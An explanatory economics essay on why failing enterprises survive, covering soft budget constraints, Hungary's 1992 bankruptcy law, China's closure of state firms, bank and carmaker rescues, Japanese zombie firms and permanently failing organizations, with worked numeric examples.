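A government could announce that it will stop covering losses, but managers may not believe it. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin, 1995) explains why. In its model, a funder can't tell good projects from bad ones until it has paid for the first stage.

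Every project costs 10 to start. A fast project then returns 15. A slow one returns nothing unless the funder spends another 10, and then it returns 14.

| | Fast project | Slow project, finished | Slow project, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Return | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Funder's gain or loss | +5 | −6 | −10 |

A funder who recognized a slow project at the start would refuse it, because 14 is less than 20. Once the first 10 is gone, though, the choice is between spending 10 more to get 14 and getting nothing. Finishing limits the loss to 6, so the funder finishes. Managers want their projects to survive and know what the funder will do, so they propose slow projects as readily as fast ones. The funder can foresee all this and still go ahead. If a share *q* of the proposals is slow, its average gain per project is

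5 × (1 − *q*) − 6 × *q* = 5 − 11*q*

This is positive as long as fewer than 45 percent of the projects are slow.

If managers were sure that the funder would abandon slow projects, they would not propose any, and the funder would earn 5 on every project. But abandoning a slow project costs the funder 4 more than continuing to fund it. A funder who expects to deal with the same managers for years could accept that cost to build a reputation for abandoning slow projects, since deterring even one later saves 6. Although a ministry with hundreds of enterprises seems well placed to do this, the official who closes a factory faces its angry workers this year, while the savings come later and may benefit a successor.

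Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that dividing credit among many small lenders can make the threat to refuse further funding believable. Suppose a slow project needs two loans of 10 and the first bank can afford only one, so a second bank would have to provide the other. The project's return depends partly on how closely the first bank supervises it. If the second bank will take most of the return, the first has little reason to supervise, and the project may return 9 instead of 14. The second bank then refuses to lend, since it would get back less than 10, and managers, expecting this, don't propose slow projects. However, divided lenders may also refuse worthwhile slow projects, such as one that returns 24 for a total of 20.

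In this model, rescuing an enterprise is always cheaper at the time than closing it, because the new money earns back more than it costs. Governments have also rescued enterprises that would never repay even the new money, so they must have had other motives.

### Motives for rescue

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) classifies the motives for rescuing loss-making enterprises. A funder may want to recover part of an earlier investment, as in the model. Politicians may fear the voters who would lose their jobs, or think that the state has a duty to look after its enterprises as parents look after children. A government may want to stop a failure from spreading to suppliers and lenders, which is also a common argument for rescuing large private firms. Officials may rescue an enterprise in return for bribes or to hide their own mistakes.

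In *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, Guriev explains governments' reluctance to give up badly performing state enterprises by officials' wish to avoid blame. Selling an enterprise at a low price makes the loss public and exposes the official who supervised it. Continuing to support it leaves a chance that it will recover, and also gives it an advantage over private competitors that have to cover their own costs.

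The motive for rescuing a loss-making enterprise matters because a remedy for one motive may not work for another. Dividing credit among small banks discourages rescues by lenders trying to recover an investment, but it would not stop a minister worried about an election, who can pay a subsidy without expecting any of it back.

Governments also had an unusually strong reason to rescue socialist enterprises, which provided apartments, canteen meals, holidays, medical treatment and kindergartens as well as wages. If one closed, a family could lose its childcare and its doctor along with its income. Kornai describes a choice between efficiency and security, which he considers harder than the better-known choice between inflation and unemployment.

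### Subsidies, credit and unpaid bills

Subsidies are the most visible form of rescue, but an enterprise can get the same relief if the tax office postpones its taxes or a state bank reschedules its old loans and grants new ones. It can also leave its suppliers unpaid. Kornai calls this forced credit, because the supplier becomes a lender without agreeing to. A supplier that isn't paid often can't pay its own suppliers, so the debts form long chains.

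In Hungary, forced credit grew as the state withdrew its direct support. Subsidies fell from 12 percent of GDP to under 3 percent. Kornai's figures for forced credit, which leave out debts below 25 million forints, are:

| | Enterprises owed money | Unpaid bills, billion forints |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1988 | 208 | 45.5 |
| End of 1990 | 432 | 90.5 |
| November 1991 | 1,017 | 159.8 |
| April 1992 | 1,143 | 197.0 |
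| December 1992 | 642 | 104.0 |
| December 1993 | 638 | 99.0 |

Inflation explains some of the rise in unpaid bills, but they also grew relative to outstanding bank credit to enterprises, from 63 percent in 1990 to 132 percent in 1991. Unpaid suppliers were by then a larger source of credit than the banks. Many of these suppliers were probably sound firms unwillingly keeping weak ones open.

### Hungary's bankruptcy law

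Hungary responded with a bankruptcy law that took effect on January 1, 1992. Any firm with a debt more than 90 days overdue had to file for reorganization or liquidation within eight days, as Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi explain in *Hungary's bankruptcy experience, 1992-93*. Managers who did not file risked prosecution. This rule, known as the automatic trigger, addressed the problem in Dewatripont and Maskin's model because starting proceedings no longer depended on a creditor or ministry that might prefer to wait.

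More than 25,000 cases followed, far more than the lawmakers had expected. There were 10,184 filings for liquidation in 1992 and 7,242 in 1993. The courts announced the start of 2,227 liquidations in 1992, compared with 159 in the 28 months to the end of 1988. Forced credit fell by almost half between April and December 1992, which Kornai took as a sign that the bankruptcies were improving payment discipline.

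The outcomes of the cases Gray and her co-authors sampled made some economic sense. Better firms were more likely to enter reorganization and come out of it successfully, while worse firms failed in reorganization or went directly to liquidation. Reorganization was also surprisingly quick, partly because the courts had little to do once they had approved a case.

Liquidation worked less well. Creditors went to great lengths to avoid filing for it, and firms that entered it were likely to survive indefinitely, so the number of filings overstates the number of closures. Gray and her co-authors also thought it likely that people were profiting by moving valuable assets out of firms before bankruptcy. Creditors who expect no valuable assets to be left have little reason to force a firm to close.

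The trigger also applied to firms that were not failing, because it covered debts of any size, regardless of what other firms owed the debtor. Suppose firm B owes 60 million forints to firm C, and firm A owes B 100 million but doesn't pay. On paper, B is worth 40 million more than it owes, but if it has no cash and its debt to C is 90 days overdue, its managers have to file. Unpaid bills were common, so this could happen to many sound firms at once.

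In *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode* (1999), Bonin and Schaffer conclude that Hungary's bankruptcy trigger did more harm than good. They argue that banks and other firms were already imposing hard budget constraints before the law required it, and that the trigger mainly worsened a shortage of credit and disrupted business. In *Banks, firms, bad debts and bankruptcy in Hungary 1991-4* (1995), they found that highly unprofitable firms' share of bank credit hardly changed in 1992, although the state banks' recorded bad loans grew enormously that year. The banks therefore seem to have been recognizing old bad loans rather than making new ones to failing firms.

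That evidence is about banks, though, and the 1991 figures for unpaid bills suggest that discipline between firms was still poor. Hungary was also losing export markets as Comecon, the socialist trade bloc, collapsed, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the law and how much from firms having to sell to Western buyers or fail. The law also had drawbacks. By the end of 1992 more than 12 percent of the workforce was unemployed, in a country where vacancies had outnumbered jobseekers until May 1990, although recession hit every post-socialist economy, whatever its bankruptcy law.

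Hungary repealed the trigger after 18 months. Kornai worried that enterprises might start to expect the state to rescue them. He compared the government to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and observed that politicians usually avoid binding themselves. The government was already making exceptions, several of them after bargaining. Kornai wanted the law to set the conditions for any rescue, with a firm end date and full publicity, because each private deal gives other enterprises a reason to expect one.

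Other governments moved more slowly. Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovenia hesitated over modern bankruptcy laws. In the second half of 1992, Russia's central bank lent enormous sums to nearly bankrupt state enterprises so that they could keep and pay their workers.

### How China closed its smaller state firms

China closed far more state firms than Hungary, and did so by government decision. In 1999 the Communist Party's Central Committee formally adopted the slogan "Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small", which meant that the state would close or sell small enterprises and group large ones into conglomerates it controlled. Hsieh and Song (2015), in *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small*, tracked the results using a yearly survey of every state-owned industrial firm and all but the smallest private ones.

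From 1991 to 1995, only 0.9 percent of state firms closed each year. At that rate, 92 percent of them would still have been open after nine years. From 1998 to 2007, the annual closure rate was 13.2 percent, slightly above the 12.0 percent among private firms. Of about 50,700 state firms in 1998, about 38,100 had closed by 2007, 5,000 had been privatized, and 7,600 were still under state control.

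The government mostly closed the firms one would expect. The closed firms had employed about 400 people each on average in 1998, compared with about 1,700 at those the state kept. They had also been much less productive. The following figures are converted from Hsieh and Song's log differences, with private firms that operated throughout the period set at 100:

| | Closed by 2007 | Sold by 2007 | Still state-owned in 2007 |
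|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker, 1998 | 32 | 59 | 60 |
| Value added per worker, 2007 | – | 76 | 72 |
| Value added per unit of capital, 1998 | 29 | 42 | 35 |
| Value added per unit of capital, 2007 | – | 57 | 47 |

The state firms that survived became more productive relative to private firms, whether or not the government sold them, partly because they laid off workers. Employment fell by 27 percent at the firms the state kept and by 21 percent at those it sold, while it rose by 37 percent at surviving private firms. The Great Lakes mines had also raised output per worker mainly by doing without surplus staff.

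The firms the government sold did not improve much more than those it kept, but that comparison is a poor test of privatization because the government chose which firms to sell. *Privatization and Productivity in China* (Chen, Igami and colleagues, 2018) adjusts for that choice and finds that privatization raised productivity in both the short and the long run.

State firms' capital productivity improved less than their labor productivity. In 2007 the remaining state firms still produced less than half as much value added per unit of capital as private firms. State firms founded after 1998 matched private firms in output per worker but also lagged in output per unit of capital. This pattern would be expected if state firms could still borrow cheaply, which would mean that limits on their spending had tightened more for wages than for machinery.

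The plan was also carried out unevenly. Many small state firms stayed open, and among the smallest tenth of state firms that survived to 2007, only about a third had been privatized. The small firms that remained under state control fell further behind private firms in output per worker, while the large ones caught up.

Using a model of the whole industrial sector, Hsieh and Song estimate that closing and privatizing state firms accounted for about 3 percent of China's industrial growth from 1998 to 2007 and none from 2007 to 2012. Reforming the firms the state kept and founding new ones accounted for 21 percent in the first period and 18 percent in the second. Most of the rest came from the growth of private firms. In their model, as in Hsieh and Klenow's, every firm makes its own version of a product, so a closure frees workers and machines but also removes a product from the market. That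 assumption may make the gain from closures look smaller than it was.

Privatization slowed after 2007, although state firms continued to close at 15.8 percent a year until 2012. Tianqi Gu argues in a working paper that the reforms strengthened the state sector by leaving it with monopolies in critical industries, and that President Xi Jinping has relied on it more since 2012. Managers of the large enterprises answer to a state holding company for their profits, but the Communist Party still appoints the heads of the holding companies. So a poor manager may lose a post without the enterprise being in danger of closing.

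### China's campaign against price wars

Excess capacity is now a problem among China's private manufacturers as well as its state firms. Makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars have cut prices until many of them lose money, a kind of competition Chinese officials call "involution". On July 1, 2025, the Party's Central Commission for Financial and Economic Affairs, which Xi chairs, called for curbs on disorderly low-price competition and for the orderly closure of outdated capacity.

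Local governments are one reason such capacity stays open. Suppose ten provinces each have a solar factory, and closing one would cost its province 5 in lost wages and taxes but raise profits at each of the other nine by 1. The country would gain 4 overall, but each province has a reason to support its own factory and wait for the others to close theirs.

China's Regulations on Fair Competition Review, in force since August 2024, bar local authorities from giving particular firms tax breaks or selective subsidies unless a law or the State Council, China's cabinet, allows it. But a department that issues a measure on its own also reviews it, so an agency that wants to save a local factory may be judging its own plan.

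The campaign's two aims can also conflict. If officials raise prices before the weakest factories close, those factories lose less money and cost their provinces less to support. Higher prices would then protect them as a subsidy does, with customers paying instead of taxpayers.

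## Rescues of large private firms and lending to insolvent ones

Governments also rescue private companies, mostly large ones. A restaurant's closure does little wider damage, because its landlord can find another tenant and its cooks can find other jobs. But when a carmaker closes, hundreds of suppliers lose their biggest customer at once. Some of them fail, which leaves other carmakers short of parts. Banks lose the money they lent, and the government risks losing votes in the factory towns. A government may therefore expect a closure to cost more than a rescue, however badly the firm was run.

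### Why lenders charge large firms less

Lenders who expect a rescue accept a lower interest rate. Let *d* be the chance that a firm defaults in a given year, *L* the share of the loan its lenders would then lose, and *p* the chance that the government would repay them. On top of the rate for a perfectly safe loan, lenders need about

extra interest rate = *d* × *L* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a firm owes $100 billion, has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year, and would cost its lenders half their money if it did. Without any prospect of rescue, it pays an extra 1 percent in interest, or $1 billion a year. If lenders think a rescue is 80 percent likely, it pays an extra $200 million. The firm saves $800 million a year even if no rescue ever happens.

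For a carmaker this saving is small compared with the cost of steel, parts and wages. It matters much more to a bank, whose main business is borrowing money and lending it out. A chapter on banks "too important to fail" in the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated the advantage of the largest banks in 2011–12 at up to $70 billion a year in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area.

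These estimates are rough because nobody can observe what a large bank would pay to borrow if lenders expected no rescue. Economists compare large banks with small ones instead, but large banks also borrow more cheaply because their bonds are easier to resell. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office ran 42 statistical models of American banks' borrowing costs. In all 42, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but more than half showed the opposite for 2011 to 2013. Lenders may have come to doubt that governments would rescue banks again, or they may have stopped worrying about defaults, in which case the promise of a rescue was worth little at the time.

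After the 2008 crisis, regulators tried to reduce both *d* and *p*. They made large banks finance more of their lending with shareholders' money, so that a bank could lose more before it defaulted. They also made the largest banks issue long-term bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that bondholders rather than taxpayers bear the losses.

Switzerland had such a plan ready when depositors fled Credit Suisse in March 2023, but did not use it. Instead, the authorities arranged a sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. The government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans. The regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, but investors in the much larger stock of bonds designed for this situation lost nothing. UBS gave up the guarantees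 that August, so taxpayers did not pay for them. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, later concluded that the original plan would have been workable. Lenders to other large banks had good reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

Credit Suisse did not survive as an independent bank, but its size protected its depositors and most of its lenders. The merged bank has assets worth about twice Switzerland's yearly output, which makes it even harder to close.

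### General Motors and Chrysler

General Motors' (GM) share of new car sales in the United States fell from 45 percent in 1980 to 19.5 percent in 2009, but the company still had many of the dealers and the generous wage and benefit contracts of its better years. GM and Chrysler ran short of money in late 2008, when car sales collapsed and banks had nearly stopped lending. The Bush administration agreed to lend GM $13.4 billion and Chrysler $4 billion from TARP, a $700 billion fund Congress had created to stabilize the financial system. The New Bagehot Project's *Resolution and Restructuring* notes that some observers doubted Congress had meant the fund for carmakers. The Canadian government joined the rescue when it learned that the United States was helping.

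The Obama administration attached stricter conditions. In March 2009 it rejected GM's and Chrysler's recovery plans, made GM's chief executive resign and gave Chrysler a month to agree on an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat. Each company then went through bankruptcy in about six weeks. In each case, a new company, financed mostly by the US and Canadian governments, bought the useful factories and brands, and the old company kept most of the debts and the unwanted plants. GM's shareholders got nothing. The US government took 60.8 percent of the new GM, a health-care trust for retired union members 17.5 percent, Canada and Ontario 11.7 percent, and the old bondholders 10 percent.

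GM's plan of April 2009 set out the cuts:

| GM in the United States | 2008 | Planned for the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 47 | 34 |
| Hourly workers | about 61,000 | 40,000 |
| Dealers | 6,246 | 3,605 |

The company also gave up the Pontiac, Saturn, Hummer and Saab brands. Like the Great Lakes mines, it had waste to remove and needed someone to cover its losses in the meantime. GM made a profit in 2010, and the Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013. The Treasury had lost about $10.5 billion on GM and $1.3 billion on Chrysler. A profit on GMAC, GM's former finance company, reduced the net loss on the $79.7 billion programme to $9.3 billion.

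### Whether the car rescue paid

Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, economists who had worked on the rescue for President Obama, defended it in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (2015). They argued that no private lender could have financed bankruptcies of that size in early 2009, and that without government money the companies would probably have been liquidated and taken down suppliers that other carmakers also used. They were relieved by the result and thought the industry had helped the wider recovery more than anyone expected.

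The public finances gained as well as lost. One estimate put the benefit of avoiding a worst-case collapse at $32.3 billion over 2009 and 2010, from taxes that people went on paying and benefits they did not need. Against a loss of $11.8 billion on the two carmakers, the rescue covered its cost if the chance of that collapse was at least

11.8 / 32.3 = 37 percent

The Economic Policy Institute argues in *By Saving Billions in Retiree Health and Pension Benefits* that even Goolsbee and Krueger undercounted the gains. The extra savings it counts would lower the threshold further.

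Critics think the collapse was much less likely. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* concludes that the intervention distorted the bankruptcy process to rescue companies that an ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved, perhaps with less intrusive government help. Ford avoided bankruptcy, but it had borrowed more than $23 billion in 2006, when banks were still willing to lend.

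Critics object most to how the government treated Chrysler's lenders. The secured lenders, who are normally paid first in bankruptcy, got 29 cents on the dollar, while the union's health-care trust, an unsecured creditor, got 55 percent of the new company. Defenders reply that the lenders would have done no better in a liquidation, and that the government could give its own money to whomever it needed to keep the factories running. Even so, lenders who saw this may charge higher interest to other struggling companies with strong unions, which would offset some of the cheap credit that companies get for being large.

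Neither side's calculations include the cost to competitors. According to Steven Rattner, who led the administration's car task force, Goolsbee himself had argued against saving Chrysler because most of its customers would have switched to GM and Ford. Ford, which took no rescue money, had to keep competing with two rivals that had shed most of their debts.

### Japan's zombie firms

Private banks also keep failing companies open. The best-studied case is Japan after its asset bubble burst. Share prices fell about 60 percent within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many companies had borrowed against land and could no longer repay. They became zombie firms, which go for long periods without earning enough to cover their interest payments and survive on continued credit. Daiei, Japan's top retailer in the 1970s, was the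 most famous of them. Noahpinion's *Will China, Inc. be zombified?* describes how UFJ and other large banks kept it going with cheap loans until a more successful retailer, Aeon, bought it.

The banks kept lending partly because of how regulators counted their losses. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) explains that a bank usually had to set aside 70 percent of a loan's value if it classified the borrower as at risk. If it eased the terms instead, it could move the loan to a milder category and set aside at most 15 percent. On a loan of 10 billion yen, easing the terms reduced the bank's required reserves by at least 5.5 billion yen. A bank close to the international minimum for capital could fall below it by classifying many such loans honestly. Unlike the funder in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, such a bank might keep lending just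 to postpone admitting a loss.

The government made this easier. It insisted as late as 1997 that the banks would need no public money, and it pressed them to lend more to small and medium-sized firms. Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, whose work Caballero and his co-authors summarize, found that between 1993 and 1999 bank credit to poorly performing firms often increased. An increase was more likely when the bank itself was weak or belonged to the same business group as the borrower.

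Caballero and his co-authors identified zombies by their interest payments. They wanted to know whether zombies made their industries less profitable, and if they had defined zombies as unprofitable firms, the answer would have been yes by construction. For each listed firm they calculated the least interest that even a very safe borrower would pay:

minimum interest = short-term prime rate × short-term loans + average long-term prime rate of the last five years × long-term loans + lowest recent rate on convertible bonds × bonds

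The prime rate is what banks charge their best customers. Convertible bonds pay little interest because their holders can exchange them for shares. Suppose a firm has 10 billion yen of short-term loans when the prime rate is 2 percent, 20 billion of long-term loans at 3 percent, and 10 billion of bonds at 0.5 percent. Its minimum interest bill is 850 million yen. If it pays only 700 million, somebody is probably subsidizing it, and the method counts it as a zombie.

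By this test, zombies made up between 5 and 15 percent of listed firms until 1993 and more than 25 percent in every year after 1994. They tended to be smaller, so their share of assets was only about 15 percent in the later years. Between 1981–1993 and 1996–2002, their share of assets rose from 3 to 10 percent in manufacturing and from 4 to 20 percent in construction. Manufacturers faced foreign competitors, so protecting them would have required very large subsidies from banks. Foreign firms took over several troubled carmakers that Japanese banks might otherwise have supported.

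The test misses cases where a bank lends new money at a normal rate so that the borrower can repay an old loan, and it can mistake a healthy firm for a zombie if the firm pays off its debts in the middle of the year. Zombies' share of assets in 2002 was 15 percent in the main version of the test and ranged from 11 to 28 percent across 18 alternative versions. All 18 alternatives show the share rising in the 1990s.

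### The harm to healthy competitors

A zombie keeps workers whom better firms could employ and sells at prices that better firms have to match. Caballero and his co-authors therefore expected healthy firms to invest and hire less where there were more zombies. They estimated that when zombies held 10 percentage points more of an industry's assets, a healthy firm's yearly investment was lower by about 2.3 percent of its capital. Some of that drop may reflect bad times in the industry, which would also discourage zombies from investing. Subtracting the drop among zombies leaves an effect of 0.9 percent of capital.

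Between 1993 and 2002, a typical healthy wholesaler invested less than it would have if zombies had stayed as rare as in the 1980s. The total shortfall was 43 percent of its capital, or more than three and a half years' worth of investment, though the more cautious estimate is 17 percent. With fewer zombies, healthy property companies would have had between 3 and 9.5 percent more employment growth over the decade.

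Industries with more zombie firms cut fewer jobs than others, but they created far fewer, and their productivity grew more slowly. The link with productivity growth shrank by more than half when Caballero and his co-authors looked only at manufacturing and left out two extreme industries.

Fabiano Schivardi, Enrico Sette and Guido Tabellini argued in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (2020) that some of the apparent harm could come from how firms are sorted into healthy firms and zombies. Suppose firms' performance follows a bell curve and the weakest 2 percent are zombies. A slump then lowers every firm's performance by one standard deviation, which turns 16 percent of them into zombies. The healthy firms' average falls by 0.77 standard deviations, but the zombies' average falls by only 0.15, because many firms that were recently healthy have joined them. Healthy firms therefore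 appear to suffer more where zombies are common, even though the slump caused the whole decline.

Caballero and his co-authors are less exposed to this problem because they sorted firms by interest payments. They also found that the productivity gap between healthy firms and zombies widened where there were more zombies, whereas it would narrow in the bell-curve example. But that result disappeared when they allowed for permanent differences between firms. The effect on investment was more robust, but the effect on hiring became too uncertain to rely on when they controlled for each firm's sales growth.

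*Lending to Unhealthy Firms* points out that some zombie firms may have been good at what they did but short of money. A loan to such a firm may be sound if it lets the firm restructure or buy better machinery.

### How many zombie firms there are now

Most recent counts compare earnings with interest payments, but they differ in the details:

| Firms covered | Test | Zombies' share |
|---|---|---|
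| Listed firms in 14 rich countries, 2017 | Earnings below interest for two years, and a low stock-market value | 15% of firms (4% in the late 1980s) |
| Ten Asian economies, latest figure | Earnings below interest for three years | 21.4% of company debt (under 10% in 2008) |
| Non-financial firms in China, 2024 | Earnings below interest | 16% of assets (5% in 2018) |
| Firms in China, first half of 2026 | Earnings before depreciation below interest | 12.5% of firms (about 6% in 2019) |

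The figures for rich countries come from Banerjee and Hofmann's *Corporate zombies* (2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Asian figure is from the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 stability report, as described in Asianet Newsable's *IMF: 'Zombie' firms hold 21.4% of corporate debt in 10 Asian nations* (2026). The figures for China come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited in The Business Times' *China’s US$3 trillion of hidden bad debt prolongs economic pain* (2026), and from calculations by the French bank Natixis, given in HK01's Chinese-language interview *專家訪談* (2026).

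The share of firms can't be compared directly with the share of debt, because a few large firms can hold much of the debt. In the rich countries, zombies were 15 percent of listed firms but had only 8 percent of the capital and 5 percent of the employees. Banerjee and Hofmann think the true shares are higher, since small unlisted firms may be more likely to be zombies. They counted a firm as a zombie only if its stock-market value was low, to avoid counting young companies that lose money now but have good prospects.

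Japan's pattern of lending seems to have reappeared in parts of Asia. The Business Times describes the owner of a Chinese plastics business who can't afford the payments on a $730,000 loan. His bank lets him defer them and so avoids reporting another bad loan. Chinese banks officially report 1.5 percent of their loans as bad, while one analyst puts the real figure at about 10 percent. Across the ten Asian economies, banks with below-median capital for their country have 16 percent of their loans with zombies, compared with 12 percent for the others.

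In the euro area, by contrast, the European Central Bank study *Rising bankruptcies, resilient loan books* (Bednarek, Coulier and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic evidence that banks were delaying the recognition of bad loans, even though bankruptcies were rising.

Economists disagree about how far low interest rates are to blame for the rise in zombie firms. A firm that owes $100 million and earns $3 million a year can't pay 5 percent interest but can pay 2 percent, so low rates remove the pressure to restructure or close. Low rates should also reduce the number of firms that earn too little to cover their interest, yet that number rose while rates fell. *The rise of zombie firms*, an earlier study for the Bank for International Settlements, found that lower rates tend to raise the share of zombies even after accounting for other causes. Banerjee and Hofmann found the same link and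 concluded that it works through firms' dependence on outside finance.

But a weak economy produces both low rates and weak firms, so it's hard to tell how much of the weakness comes from low rates. Weak banks are a rival explanation. The OECD's *Breaking the Shackles* attributes about a third of zombie firms' effect on capital misallocation in Europe directly to the health of banks. Another OECD study, *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation*, suggests that bankruptcy reforms may also reduce the capital stuck in zombie firms by making restructuring easier and failure less costly for entrepreneurs.

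The harm to the wider economy is just as uncertain. In the OECD's data for 2003 to 2013, *The Walking Dead?* found lower investment and hiring at typical healthy firms in industries where zombies held more of the capital. Banerjee and Hofmann estimate that each extra percentage point of zombies lowers a country's productivity growth by about 0.1 points in the long run. If that is right, the rise in the zombie share from 4 to 15 percent would have lowered growth by 1.1 points a year, about as much as productivity has grown each year in many rich countries. Zombies probably didn't do that much damage by themselves, and some of the link must come from slow growth creating zombies.

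Most zombie firms eventually stop being zombies. Of those that Banerjee and Hofmann identified since the mid-1980s, about 25 percent had left the market through bankruptcy or takeover, and about 60 percent had recovered enough that they no longer counted as zombies. The recovered firms still invested less and were less productive than firms that had never been zombies. By 2017 they had a 17 percent chance of relapsing within a year, three times the risk for firms that had never been zombies.

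## Permanently failing organizations and long-lived government agencies

A zombie firm stays open because its bank would rather keep lending than admit a loss. An organization's workers, its suppliers and the town that taxes it also lose something when it closes. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), the sociologists Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker built a general theory of survival on this fact. A permanently failing organization, in their sense, performs badly for a long time but survives because the people who depend on it prevail over those who would gain from closing it.

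### How falling performance creates defenders

Meyer and Zucker argue that an organization's performance depends heavily on management, while its persistence depends on the competing interests of owners, managers, workers and the public. Economists in Alchian's tradition, by contrast, expect performance and persistence to go together.

These groups want different things from the organization. Owners want a return on their money. Workers want their jobs, which pay the same whether the firm earns 10 percent on its capital or nothing, and suppliers want more orders. While profits are good, everyone wants the firm to stay open, so nobody has to defend it. When profits fall, owners have less reason to keep it open, but the other groups have as much reason as before and must now act to keep what they have.

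Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers who would each earn $8,000 a year less elsewhere. If it closed, its suppliers and town would together lose $2 million a year. The owners could sell the site and machinery and earn $3 million a year on the proceeds.

| Factory's yearly profit | Owners' yearly gain from keeping it open | Everyone else's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $6 million | $10 million |
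| $3 million | none | $10 million |
| $1 million | −$2 million | $10 million |
| −$8 million | −$11 million | $10 million |

In the third row, the owners want to close the factory, and the others would lose five times what the owners would gain. The others can make up the owners' $2 million through lower pay or lower taxes, lobby for a subsidy, or buy the factory themselves. Saving the factory would cost the others more than it is worth to them only in the last row, and even then a government might pay the difference.

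Saving the factory does not make it perform better. The mines around the Great Lakes recovered largely by cutting surplus staff, but people who have fought to save their jobs are unlikely to vote for that. If the owners have sold their stake or stopped paying attention, nobody with influence cares enough about high profits to insist on them, and the factory can go on performing poorly for years.

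The factory is failing only by its owners' standard. The table lists only the people who would lose from a closure, which makes closing the factory look like a mistake. Rival suppliers and rival towns would gain some of what those people lost, and customters might get a cheaper product. The people who would gain are scattered and may never have heard of the factory, so they don't turn up at meetings about its future.

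### Rath Packing

Workers who depend on a company sometimes take it over to keep it going. In 1980, a local branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers led a change to employee ownership at Rath Packing, once one of the largest meatpackers in the United States. Whyte's *Philadelphia Story* calls this the precedent for other union-led plans. In 1981, a branch of the United Automobile Workers led a similar change at Hyatt-Clark Industries.

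Despite worker ownership, Rath was bankrupt by January 1985, when more than 100 of its workers filled the courtroom to hear proposals for what remained of the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ailing Rath Seeks Way to Salvage What's Left* (1985). One proposal was for the workers to invest millions more and reopen it as a slaughtering and processing plant. Rath's president proposed selling a plant in nearby Columbus Junction and continuing as a regional packer with about 500 jobs in Waterloo, Iowa. A third proposal was to find an outside buyer. *A Lost Dream* (Redmon, Mueller and Daniels, 1985) tells the story of worker control at Rath.

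Meyer and Zucker's argument would predict the workers' willingness to invest again, because an outside investor would get only the profits, while the workers would also get their wages. But Rath had still run out of money, so "permanently" is too strong a word for it. Yitzhak Samuel argues that public legitimacy and the type of owner can keep a failing organization alive, though under harsher conditions, until it becomes less dependable than others will accept and has to declare bankruptcy.

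### Owners with different exit thresholds

In a small business the owner and the main dependent are often the same person. Gimeno, Folta and colleagues (1997), in *Survival of the Fittest?*, asked why some new firms survive while others that perform equally well do not. Their answer is that each owner has a different exit threshold. Roughly,

exit threshold = income from the best alternative − cost of switching to it − value of running one's own business

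Suppose two shop owners each value independence at $5,000 a year. One is a trained accountant who could earn $50,000 a year in a job. Switching would cost her the equivalent of $5,000 a year, so she will close her shop if it earns less than $40,000. The other is 58 and has worked only in his shop. He could earn $28,000 elsewhere and switching would cost him the equivalent of $6,000 a year, so he will close only if his shop earns less than $17,000. If her shop earns $38,000 and his earns $18,000, hers closes and his stays open.

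Gimeno and colleagues tested the model on 1,547 entrepreneurs who had started businesses in the United States and found strong support for it. Firms whose owners had low thresholds could continue despite comparatively poor results.

The model also explains why a quality that makes a business perform better may not help it survive. If more schooling raises a shop's earnings by $8,000 but raises the owner's outside salary by $12,000, educated owners will run better shops but close them sooner. A researcher who looked only at survival would conclude that schooling was bad for business.

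Researchers can't observe a threshold directly, so they infer it from who closes and who carries on. But an owner with large savings might also carry on through bad years and easily be mistaken for one with poor alternatives. The argument fits small firms best, since a large company's shareholders can usually move their money at little cost. It does help explain Rath, though, whose exit threshold fell when the workers became owners, because they would also lose their jobs if it closed.

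### Outlasting a better competitor

A threshold can also matter because competitors know about it. Arjen van Witteloostuijn's 1998 article *Bridging Behavioral and Economic Theories of Decline* combines two explanations of chronic failure, in which a firm performs badly for a long time without leaving its market. Organization researchers emphasized inertia, or organizations' slowness to change course, while economists emphasized strategic competition, in which each firm decides whether to stay based on what it expects its rivals to do.

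One of the economic models he cites is Pankaj Ghemawat and Barry Nalebuff's from 1985, about who leaves first when a market shrinks. In a simple version, a large plant makes 4 units a year at a cost of $5 each and a small one makes 2 units at $6. Each has to run at full capacity or shut for good. The price is

price = *A* − total units made

where *A* stands for demand and falls by 1 every year.

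| | Large plant | Small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit | $5 | $6 |
| Loses money beside its rival once *A* is below | 11 | 12 |
| Loses money alone once *A* is below | 9 | 8 |

The small plant starts losing money first because its costs are 20 percent higher, but it could survive alone in a smaller market than the large plant could. When *A* gets close to 9, the large plant will soon have to leave whatever happens, so the small plant's owners gain by waiting. The large plant's owners can foresee this. They have no reason to sit through losses, so they leave as soon as *A* drops below 11.

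The small plant's owners foresee this, so they accept a loss of $1 in the year when *A* falls from 12 to 11. They then have the market to themselves for three years and earn $9. The small plant survives without any subsidy or loyal workers, even though it is less efficient, and its customers pay for its higher costs.

Inertia could have a similar effect. If a rival knows that an organization can't exit quickly, it has to expect a long and expensive fight, and may leave instead. The result depends on the large plant being unable to shrink. If it could cut its output to 2 units at the same unit cost, it could hold out longer than the small one.

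### Funders who may prefer failure

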